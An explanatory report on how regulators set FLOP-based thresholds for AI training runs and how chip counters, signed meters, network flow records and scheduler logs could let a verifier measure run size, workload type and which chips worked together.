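# What each layer of AI hardware can reveal about how the chips are used

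## What regulators want to know and how training uses the hardware

Developers train and run large AI models in data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators. Accelerators are chips that do AI arithmetic at high speed, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Several governments now impose legal duties that depend on how much computation went into training a model. Officials learn that amount mostly from the developers themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these self-reports may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure the amount are growing.

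Chips draw power, move data and send messages while they work. A verifier, the party checking what the chips are doing, could measure this activity and compare it with the operator's declaration of what its chips are running. The operator is whoever runs the chips, which may be a cloud company or an AI developer with its own data centres.

### Three quantities

Most existing rules depend on the size of a training run, which is the total computation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, and a teraFLOP is a trillion operations.

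Run size is the total number of operations performed by all the chips in a run. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about 800 years at a typical working rate to perform 10^25 operations. To calculate the total, a verifier has to know the cluster membership, meaning which chips worked together on the same run. An operator has a reason to hide this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run over several cloud providers so that no provider's share reaches the reporting threshold.

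Rules also depend on workload type: whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something other than AI, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Some proposals for an international agreement would restrict large training runs and leave inference unrestricted. Rahman and Tajdari point out that enforcing such a rule requires telling the two apart on the same hardware. Heim and colleagues identify a workload's type and the amount of computation it has used as the two properties that matter for governance.

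How hard these facts are to establish depends on what the operator has already disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims, and ruling out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The paper defines large-scale as thousands of AI chips used for several months, so smaller activity is not covered. It adds that confirming the number of operations (FLOP) would not show whether the rule serves its purpose, because connecting FLOP with risk requires a separate argument.

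### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That presumption puts the model in the class "with systemic risk", whose providers must notify the European Commission and take additional safety measures. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, has the same figure. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline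 that is kept up to date.

A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers typically use about this much computation to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. To meet the indicator, the model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video.

California and New York set their thresholds at ten times the EU's main threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition in the amended text from the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy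 Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The 10^26 threshold comes from US Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

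Both state laws cover developers who have only started training and intend to pass 10^26, so the quantity matters before a run is over. California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition.

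The laws differ in which computation they count. California and New York include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In the EU, the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) asks providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples, keeps the best ten for training and does not publish the data, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety evaluations do not count, nor does exploratory research whose only product is what the researchers learned.

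This is a problem for a verifier who can observe only the hardware. The legal size of a training run includes the inference used to generate synthetic data but excludes exploratory experiments, which may involve real training on thousands of chips.

### One training step

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them by repeating one cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle processes a batch of text that may hold millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

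The cycle starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer and the model predicts each next token. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large matrices. It keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy because the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens at once. Meanwhile, memory fills with intermediate results, called activations, which the chips will soon need again.

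In the backward pass, the chips work back from the prediction errors to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass has two counterparts in the backward pass, one that calculates the gradients for the layer's own weights and one that carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and uses the same units. Rahman and Tajdari treat this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the extra operations consume energy however the operator disguises the software.

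Next the chips exchange gradients. In a large cluster, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the batch, so they must combine their gradients to give every copy the same update. This exchange loads the network with traffic that grows with the number of parameters. Engineers overlap it with the backward pass as far as they can, but when chips must wait for the network, their arithmetic units idle and their power draw drops. A model too large for one chip is split across several, which also creates traffic during the forward and backward passes.

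The step ends when the optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so the chip has to read and write several numbers per parameter but performs only a few operations on each. The speed of the update is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The update is short, and the next batch begins after it. The whole cycle commonly repeats about once a second, a rhythm called the run's iteration cadence.

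### The two phases of inference

Inference uses no gradients or optimiser. When a user sends a prompt, the chips first process all its tokens together, in a phase called prefill. Prefill uses large matrix multiplications that load the arithmetic units much as a forward pass in training does.

When generating the answer, or decoding, the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the weights from memory again, along with stored data about the earlier text. With 16-bit weights and a single user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (989 teraFLOP/s against about 3.35 terabytes per second), so its arithmetic units would be almost idle while its memory ran at full bandwidth. Operators therefore generate text for many users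 in one batch, so that each reading of the weights is used for all of them. This uses more of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Network traffic stays mostly within the small group of chips that share one copy of the model.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces answers, receives scores for them and learns from the scores, so the same run alternates between generating tokens and updating weights. A chip in such a run may spend much of its time on inference.

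### Two estimates of run size

The usual way to calculate run size from a model's design follows from the training step. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. That gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the run size in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission gives this formula in the annex as an "architecture-based approach", for some large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter works on every token. One of its examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which makes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens and comes to 7.5 × 10^22, so the model with over six times the parameters had the smaller run.

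The Commission's "hardware-based approach" starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the workload achieves. For a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calls U "GPU utilisation", which is easily confused with a counter of the same name that Nvidia's chips report. That counter measures only how often the chip is busy, and a chip can be busy all day while achieving a small fraction of its peak.

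Providers may use either method, or another, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The Commission also allows them to leave the recomputation of activations out of the count. To save memory, developers often discard activations during the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute all of them, the chips execute about eight operations per parameter per token (hardware operations), while the training algorithm needs only six (model operations). An exact count of what the chips executed would then be about a third higher than a reported figure that leaves out recomputation, and this difference is larger than the 30% error margin.

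### A run of 20,000 chips

Take a cluster of 20,000 H100-class chips that trains one model for 90 days at 40% of a 989 teraFLOP/s peak, the rate for 16-bit numbers. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so

20,000 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

By the other formula, this is enough to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on about 20 trillion tokens. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on its fifteenth day and ends well short of 10^26. If the operator had split the same chips into seven equal groups and trained a separate model on each for the same 90 days, every run would have stayed below 10^25.

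If the operator uses 8-bit numbers instead, the peak rate of an H100 doubles to about 1,980 teraFLOP/s, because smaller numbers need less circuitry per operation. At 40% of that peak, the same chips perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. The change in number format alone puts the run over the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws, neither of which gives an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one. The Commission states explicitly that all operations count equally, whatever their precision.

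The additional operations are real training. They would let the operator train the 500-billion-parameter model on about 40 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. If the operator kept to 20 trillion, the 8-bit run would finish in 45 days and still use 6.2 × 10^25 operations. In practice, 8-bit training tends to reach a smaller share of its peak speed than 16-bit training does, because some steps stay in 16-bit arithmetic and data does not move twice as fast. The run in this example would still pass 10^26 operations in 90 days at anything above 33% of the 8-bit peak.

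### Direct measurement and inferring

Four layers of the installation could supply the numbers in such a calculation:

- The chip registers the operations it performs and the traffic to and from its memory.
- The network registers the messages that chips send to one another.
- The electricity supply registers the energy that the chips draw and how the draw varies over time.
- The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, keeps records of who used which chips and for how long.

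Baker and colleagues treat on-chip features, network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters as largely independent ways to verify compliance with a rule. Heim and colleagues say that cloud providers already hold the billing information and basic technical data needed for a record of jobs.

A reading is a direct measurement if it gives the wanted quantity, or if fixed arithmetic converts it to that quantity without any assumption about the workload. A conclusion that needs such an assumption is inferred. (The noun "inference" is best kept for running finished models.) The same reading can directly measure one quantity but only allow another to be inferred. For example, an accurate power meter measures energy directly, but to convert energy to FLOP, a verifier must assume how many operations the workload performs per joule, which depends on the number format and other factors.

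If a verifier of the example run has trustworthy records of only the chips and the dates, it can calculate that the run used 1.8 million chip-days. Multiplying that by each chip's peak 8-bit throughput gives a ceiling of about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for any ordinary dense arithmetic on these chips. To decide whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP, the verifier also needs the number format and the utilisation, which it has to measure at another layer or infer.

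## Measuring on the chip: operations and memory traffic

The two figures missing from the example, the number format and the utilisation, both depend on what happens inside the chip. The case for measuring there is that the chip does all of the installation's arithmetic. A power meter or a network tap registers only side effects of multiplications, and a verifier has to estimate from these how many took place. A counter next to the arithmetic units can go up by a fixed amount with every instruction, so it measures hardware operations directly.

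During a training run, each chip's memory also holds an up-to-date share of the model's weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) bases a verification scheme on this.

AI chips already have counters that engineers use to find faults and improve performance. These track floating-point operations, memory accesses and data movement between chips (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). In *Part II*, the technical part of a three-part study of hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest reading such counters alongside memory contents, instructions, network traffic and power, since a cheating operator would then have to falsify all of them.

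### Management counters, profiling metrics and kernel profilers

Nvidia's software offers readings at several levels of detail. Those with the least overhead come from the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which data-centre software uses to check the condition of a chip. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine NVML readings once a second without measurably slowing the workload: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the chip and its host computer. The nine readings do not include a count of operations.

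The "GPU utilisation" counter is the easiest to mistake for a measure of how many operations the chip performs. Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. An A100, the H100's predecessor, has 108 multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. The counter reads 100% whether a kernel occupies one of them or all 108 for the whole period. The memory utilisation counter has the same weakness, because it measures the share of time the memory was in use rather than how many bytes moved.

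Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides more informative readings, called profiling metrics. It takes them from hardware counters and averages them over an interval, by default one second and at the shortest a tenth of a second. Nvidia's *Profiling* defines the ones that matter most here:

- Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. These are the units that multiply matrices, and they do nearly all the arithmetic in training.
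- Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
- Link traffic is the number of bytes per second that the chip sends and receives over PCIe and over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between chips.

Many operators probably collect some of this data already. Nvidia's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, which documents a tool that sends the readings to monitoring systems, lists tensor and memory activity before the metrics that users have to turn on themselves, which suggests that the tool collects both by default.

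Tensor activity is averaged over an interval, so a reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors worked at full capacity throughout, that all of them worked at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them worked at full capacity for a fifth of the time. This ambiguity doesn't affect a count of operations, because the total is the same in each case. Gaps in the record are a bigger problem. Some developer tools need the same counters as DCGM, so engineers pause DCGM while using those tools, and it returns blank values during the pause. A verifier who found a gap would have to establish whether the reason was innocent.

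Kernel profilers, such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute, read detailed counters for each kernel separately. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of monitoring with Nsight Compute at 1,200 to 5,300%, so the 90-day run in the example would take more than three years. Profilers are therefore suited to spot checks on short samples. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a model's size during inference. Its code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, profiles a model while it generates two tokens and compares the counters with a claimed minimum size. The code also tests a case in which an operator tries to make a model seem smaller by splitting its layers into many small multiplications.

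### From tensor activity to FLOP

For continuous use, then, a verifier would work from DCGM's averages. The rate of arithmetic on a chip is approximately

R ≈ A × f × K,

where A is the tensor activity, f the clock speed in cycles per second, and K the number of operations that all the tensor cores together can perform in one cycle. K depends on the number format. For 16-bit numbers on an H100 it is about 541,000, which at 1.83 billion cycles per second gives the peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

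If one of the 20,000 chips shows a tensor activity of 0.40 at that clock speed, it performs about 396 teraFLOP/s, or 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Multiplying by 20,000 reproduces the run size of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chip had lowered its clock to 1.4 billion cycles per second to stay within its power limit, the same tensor activity would mean only about 303 teraFLOP/s. The verifier must therefore record the clock speed too, which NVML makes easy.

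A test in Nvidia's documentation gives an idea of the error when the clock speed is unknown. On an A100, Nvidia ran a program that only multiplies 16-bit matrices. DCGM reported a tensor activity of 0.93, which implies 290 teraFLOP/s at the chip's peak of 312. The program measured about 253, so the estimate was 15% too high. A reduced clock speed could explain the difference, but Nvidia did not report the clock speed.

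The number format causes a larger uncertainty. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the A100's peaks as 156 teraFLOP/s for TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), 312 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and 624 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers. The DCGM metric covers both 16-bit and integer instructions, so the same tensor activity could correspond to rates that differ by a factor of four. In the example run, a verifier who knew only the tensor activity and the clock speed could not tell whether the total was above or below the 10^26 threshold.

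An estimate of operations from tensor activity is therefore inferred unless the verifier has evidence of the number format. A meter that counted the instructions for each format separately would remove the need to assume a format, because each type of instruction performs a known number of operations.

### Arithmetic per byte of memory traffic

Tensor activity and memory activity together give a workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved to or from memory. On an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a workload needs an intensity of about 295 to keep the arithmetic units busy.

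The intensity of a matrix multiplication depends mainly on how many tokens the chip processes at once. Suppose it multiplies T tokens by a square matrix of weights with d rows and d columns. Each token requires 2d² operations. With two bytes per number, the chip has to read 2d² bytes of weights, read 2Td bytes of input and write 2Td bytes of output, so the intensity is

2Td² / (2d² + 4Td) = Td / (d + 2T).

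For a matrix with d = 8,192, a plausible size for a large model, this gives the following values:

| Tokens processed at once | Typical case | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generating text for one user | 1 |
| 64 | Generating text for 64 users | 63 |
| 320 | Generating text for 320 users | 297 |
| 8,192 | Training, or reading long prompts | 2,731 |

Training and prompt reading both perform many operations per byte of memory traffic. Token generation has a low ratio of operations to bytes unless the operator serves several hundred users in one batch. Even then, the chip must read each user's stored data about the earlier text separately, which lowers the ratio for the whole job.

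The optimiser's update at the end of a training step has a very low intensity. With 32-bit numbers, Adam moves 28 bytes per parameter for about a dozen operations. The update takes much less than a second, so DCGM's default one-second average blends it with the matrix multiplications. Ten readings a second could show it as a brief drop in tensor activity while the memory stays busy. Classifiers built on telemetry use patterns like this.

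The ratio alone distinguishes heavy arithmetic from heavy memory use, which does not reliably distinguish training from inference. *Workload Classification & Health States*, the manual for a monitoring dashboard from the Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, lists both training and large-scale inference as explanations for the label "tensor-heavy compute". The dashboard applies this label when a chip's tensor activity is at least 50% and its multiprocessors are active at least 60% of the time. Token generation can also be given a misleading label. Nvidia counts a multiprocessor as active while its threads wait for memory, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting could pass the dashboard's 80% threshold for "compute-heavy".

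A very high ratio of operations to memory traffic does not prove training either. In Nvidia's test on the A100, memory activity stayed at 0.000 while the tensor cores were 93% active, because the program kept multiplying data already on the chip. Real training has to move weights, activations and gradients through memory.

### Hardware operations and model operations

Even a perfect counter on every chip would register hardware operations, whereas developers usually report model operations.

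The difference comes mainly from recomputing activations. With full recomputation, the chips execute about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Developers often recompute only some activations, which puts the total between six and eight.

Suppose the verifier has an accurate count of 6.2 × 10^25 hardware operations for the run in the example. If the run used no recomputation, this is enough to train the 500-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens. If it used full recomputation, only 4.6 × 10^25 of the operations are model operations, enough for about 15 trillion tokens. The choice of which operations to count can also affect whether a run exceeds a legal threshold. With full recomputation, a run that needs 8 × 10^25 model operations would execute about 1.07 × 10^26 hardware operations, so it would be below a 10^26 threshold by the developer's calculation but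 above it by the counter.

Other overheads widen the gap between hardware operations and model operations. Tensor cores multiply blocks of fixed size, so software adds zeros to matrices that do not fit. When a chip fails, the run goes back to its last saved state and the cluster repeats the lost work. A verifier needs the training code or the developer's records to subtract these extra operations from the count, so it has to infer the number of model operations even when it can measure the number of hardware operations.

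All of these overheads raise the count, so a complete count of hardware operations is an upper limit on the model operations that the chips performed. If all the chips in a data centre together executed fewer than 10^25 operations in a year, no run carried out entirely in that building during that year passed the EU's threshold.

### Weight snapshots

Shavit's design takes snapshots of the model's weights instead of keeping counts on the chip. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, interrupts the workload at random moments and copies the weights from memory to the operator's own storage. The firmware also records a hash of the copy, a short string calculated from the data that would change if even one weight did. The timing has to be random because an operator who could predict it would load other weights just beforehand.

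Later, an inspector reads the hashes from the chip. The operator must then produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to them. The verifier and the operator check together that the transcript would have produced those weights. A genuine transcript shows how large the run was and what data went into it.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the check has to use much less. It must also detect a forged transcript and protect the developer's secrets. Shavit left this as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, still lists it among those that require research and development.

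Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and an operator with 100,000 H100s continues a run for another 10^25 FLOP after passing it. Only snapshots from this second half are evidence of a violation, since the operator could have stopped at the limit. If the second half lasts 30 days, it takes at least 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used will have recorded at least one by the end. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, and a little over 60 inspections in that month give a 90% chance of finding some.

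Larger runs require fewer inspections. Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would be enough for a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and the same 100,000 chips. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, he assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and arrives at 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

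Taking the snapshots raises two practical difficulties. Programs store weights in different regions of memory, so the firmware has to identify which one to copy. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network and should therefore take snapshots. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the operator agrees to have monitored.

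### Signed meters

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more direct method, compute accounting, in which the chip keeps a signed running total of its own activity. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys and signs each reading with the private key, which stays inside the chip. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip and was not altered in transit. The signature does not show whether the meter counted correctly.

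O'Gara and colleagues distinguish secure meters from today's performance counters, which users can control and reset. A secure meter would count arithmetic operations, tensor-core use, memory traffic and traffic leaving the chip, and the owner would be unable to reset it.

The total must also survive a loss of power, or an operator could erase it by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total periodically, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge for one last save when the power fails. The counter also has to be large, because at 396 teraFLOP/s, a 64-bit counter that went up by one for every operation would reach its maximum in about 13 hours.

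Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. Adapting the counters that H100s already have would cost least, but software can reach them through the firmware, and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would create a single point of failure. The third option would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each would track an allowance of computation and stop part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. How well any of these designs would withstand an operator who forges readings depends on the whole path from meter to verifier.

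Signed totals from individual chips are still not enough to work out the size of a training run, because a chip's operation count does not identify the run it belongs to. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of the computation in its data centre is inference and 20% is training, when the whole facility is working on one large run. Every meter in the building could be accurate even though the claim is false. O'Gara and colleagues likewise warn that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information to decide whether a rule has been broken.

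### Counting operations across several chips

Petrie and Aarne propose to solve this by attaching the count to the data that chips exchange. Their design places a device called an interlock between each accelerator and the network, so everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it. The interlock contains or works with a monitoring processor, and an enclosure protects both from tampering.

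Simply passing on a total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A's interlock added that total to its own 2,000, it would arrive at 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations between them. Petrie and Aarne therefore keep a separate entry for each chip:

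1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new identification number for the session and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts the complete list of counts in front.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

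In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct sum. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The list for the 20,000 chips in the example run would take up about 0.6 megabytes.

The sum covers every operation on the listed chips that could have influenced the data, so the verifier can calculate the size of a run without knowing in advance which chips took part. The interlock still needs an operation count from its own accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne leave open whether this would come from performance counters, kernel analysis or an estimate based on power use.

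An operator could try to break the chain by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as if it were ordinary outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne consider having an auditor inspect samples of the incoming data and approve its hash, or having the system accept large amounts of data only after a delay. If the system stopped each run at 10^26 FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by repeated restarts. If separate clusters were training one model at the same time, even a delay of a few seconds could slow the run considerably.

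The method also doesn't fully match the legal definitions. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it can miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data, which the EU's count can include.

### Availability of trusted meters

No chip maker sells an accelerator with a meter of this kind. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari also places it among the least mature of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their monitoring system, but it measures power and does not count operations.

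Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their importance in frontier development.

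A firmware update would be faster because it could reach chips already in use, but it would need the manufacturer's cooperation and rely on those chips' existing protection. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding a monitoring device to existing servers. One option is to replace the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster, because data for other servers already passes through it and it can read the accelerator's memory.

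## Measuring on the network: which chips work together

If the operator in the earlier example divides its 20,000 chips among seven separate models, every run stays below the EU's threshold. A verifier cannot distinguish this from a single large run by counting operations, but it can by looking at network traffic. In a single run, data passes among all 20,000 chips in every training step, whereas in seven separate runs it stays within groups of about 2,860 chips.

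Network switches handle all messages between servers and can record which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. These records measure communication directly, but to infer cluster membership from them, a verifier has to assume that chips in the same run exchange data and chips in different runs do not. This assumption is safe for conventional training. *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train over the internet, describes conventional training as many accelerators advancing in lockstep, which requires them to exchange data in every step.

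### Links inside and between servers

A server typically holds eight accelerators, which exchange data over NVLink. Some newer designs extend NVLink across a whole rack, such as the 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Servers connect to each other through InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or RoCE, a fast form of Ethernet. *Agora* puts the speed at hundreds of gigabytes (GB) per second inside a server and tens of GB per second between servers. A common link of 400 gigabits per second, for example, carries 50 GB per second.

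Data centres also have a second, slower network. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes this frontend network, which carries training data, saved copies of the model, logs and remote management, from the backend network, which carries training traffic between accelerators. A verifier needs to measure the backend to learn which chips work together, while the frontend shows what enters and leaves the building.

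### Four ways to divide a model

Developers divide the work of training in several ways, and large runs combine them. For example, suppose a developer trains 64 copies of a model with 70 billion parameters, each on one server with eight chips. The model's gradients fill 140 GB as 16-bit numbers, and every step processes four million tokens, or 62,500 per copy.

In data parallelism, each copy processes its own share of the batch. A common way to combine the gradients afterwards is to arrange the copies in a ring:

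1. Each copy divides its gradients into 64 pieces of about 2.2 GB.
2. In each of 63 rounds, every copy sends one piece to the next copy in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it. At the end, each copy holds one piece that is complete.
3. In another 63 rounds, the copies pass the complete pieces around the ring until all of them have the full sum.

Each copy therefore sends

2 × (63/64) × 140 GB ≈ 276 GB

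per step. Each of its eight chips sends about 34.5 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds on a 50 GB/s link. The arithmetic of the step takes about eight seconds on these 512 chips, so the exchange can overlap with it. The volume hardly depends on the number of copies. With 1,000 copies instead of 64, each would send just under 280 GB.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications between chips. Each chip calculates part of the result for every token, and the chips must combine these parts several times in each layer. Suppose the model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. In a standard design, the chips combine results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so each of the eight chips sends about 9 megabytes per token, or 570 GB per step. That is more than 16 times what each chip sends in the gradient exchange. Sending it over a 50 GB/s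 link would take over 11 seconds, longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism among chips connected by NVLink, where its traffic never passes through the switches between servers.

With pipeline parallelism, different servers hold successive groups of layers. One server sends its activations to the next during the forward pass and receives gradients back during the backward pass. For 62,500 tokens, this traffic is only about 1 GB in each direction per step. The messages are all the same size because the servers process the batch in equal portions.

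Expert parallelism applies to models with many sub-networks, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. It places the experts on different chips. In every layer that has experts, the chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then get the results back. A chip may exchange data with many others, and the amounts vary with the text.

### Traffic when serving a model

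Inference largely repeats the communication of the forward pass, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a performance model for AI clusters. A model too large for one chip therefore produces tensor, pipeline or expert traffic while it answers users. Copies of the model don't exchange gradients, since 64 copies serving users can each work alone. The timing also differs. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), which proposes a method for serving models, describes training workloads as stable and homogeneous, and inference as bursty, often with unpredictable traffic.

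The answers take up very little network capacity. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that a chip in a large serving cluster generates 2,000 tokens per second and that the packaging around each token adds about 200 bytes. That comes to 0.4 megabytes per second. A chip in the training example sends an average of over 4 gigabytes per second to other servers, about 10,000 times as much.

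Heavy traffic between servers can come from running a model as well as from training one. Some operators process prompts on one group of chips and generate the answers on another, which means moving large amounts of stored data about the text between the two groups. A traffic pattern that repeats with every step of the computation is better evidence of training, although scientific simulations can produce one too.

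### Reconstructing jobs from flow records

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMPrism* how much of this structure a network operator can recover without seeing the jobs. They built their system for a training platform whose hundreds of internal users and partner companies rent machines and keep their configurations private. The platform's switches copy parts of passing packets to a separate server. This yields flow records, which list each transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through. LLMPrism uses these records and does not need the contents of the transfers.

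LLMPrism first groups chips that exchange data over the network and merges groups that share a chip. In the 512-chip example, this would produce eight groups of 64 instead of one job, because the first chip in each server exchanges gradients with the first chip in other servers, the second with the second, and so on. The traffic that connects the eight chips within a server runs over NVLink, so it doesn't appear in the network's flow records. LLMPrism therefore uses the platform's record of which chip is in which server to merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. This works for jobs that fill their servers, but it would combine two jobs that each used four chips in every one of the same servers. A job that fits inside a single server would leave no flow records.

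LLMPrism next distinguishes data-parallel pairs of chips from pipeline pairs. It divides each pair's transfers into training steps by looking for sudden changes in the gaps between transfers, which are much shorter within a step than between steps. It then counts the different transfer sizes in each step. If there is usually only one size, it classifies the pair as pipeline. Otherwise it classifies the pair as data-parallel, because a gradient exchange is so large that it breaks up into transfers of various sizes. Finally, it corrects mistakes by applying the rule that if chip A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.

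LLMPrism rebuilds the timeline using the burst of gradient traffic that ends every step. It marks the end of the step at the end of the burst and treats the gaps between transfers as computing time.

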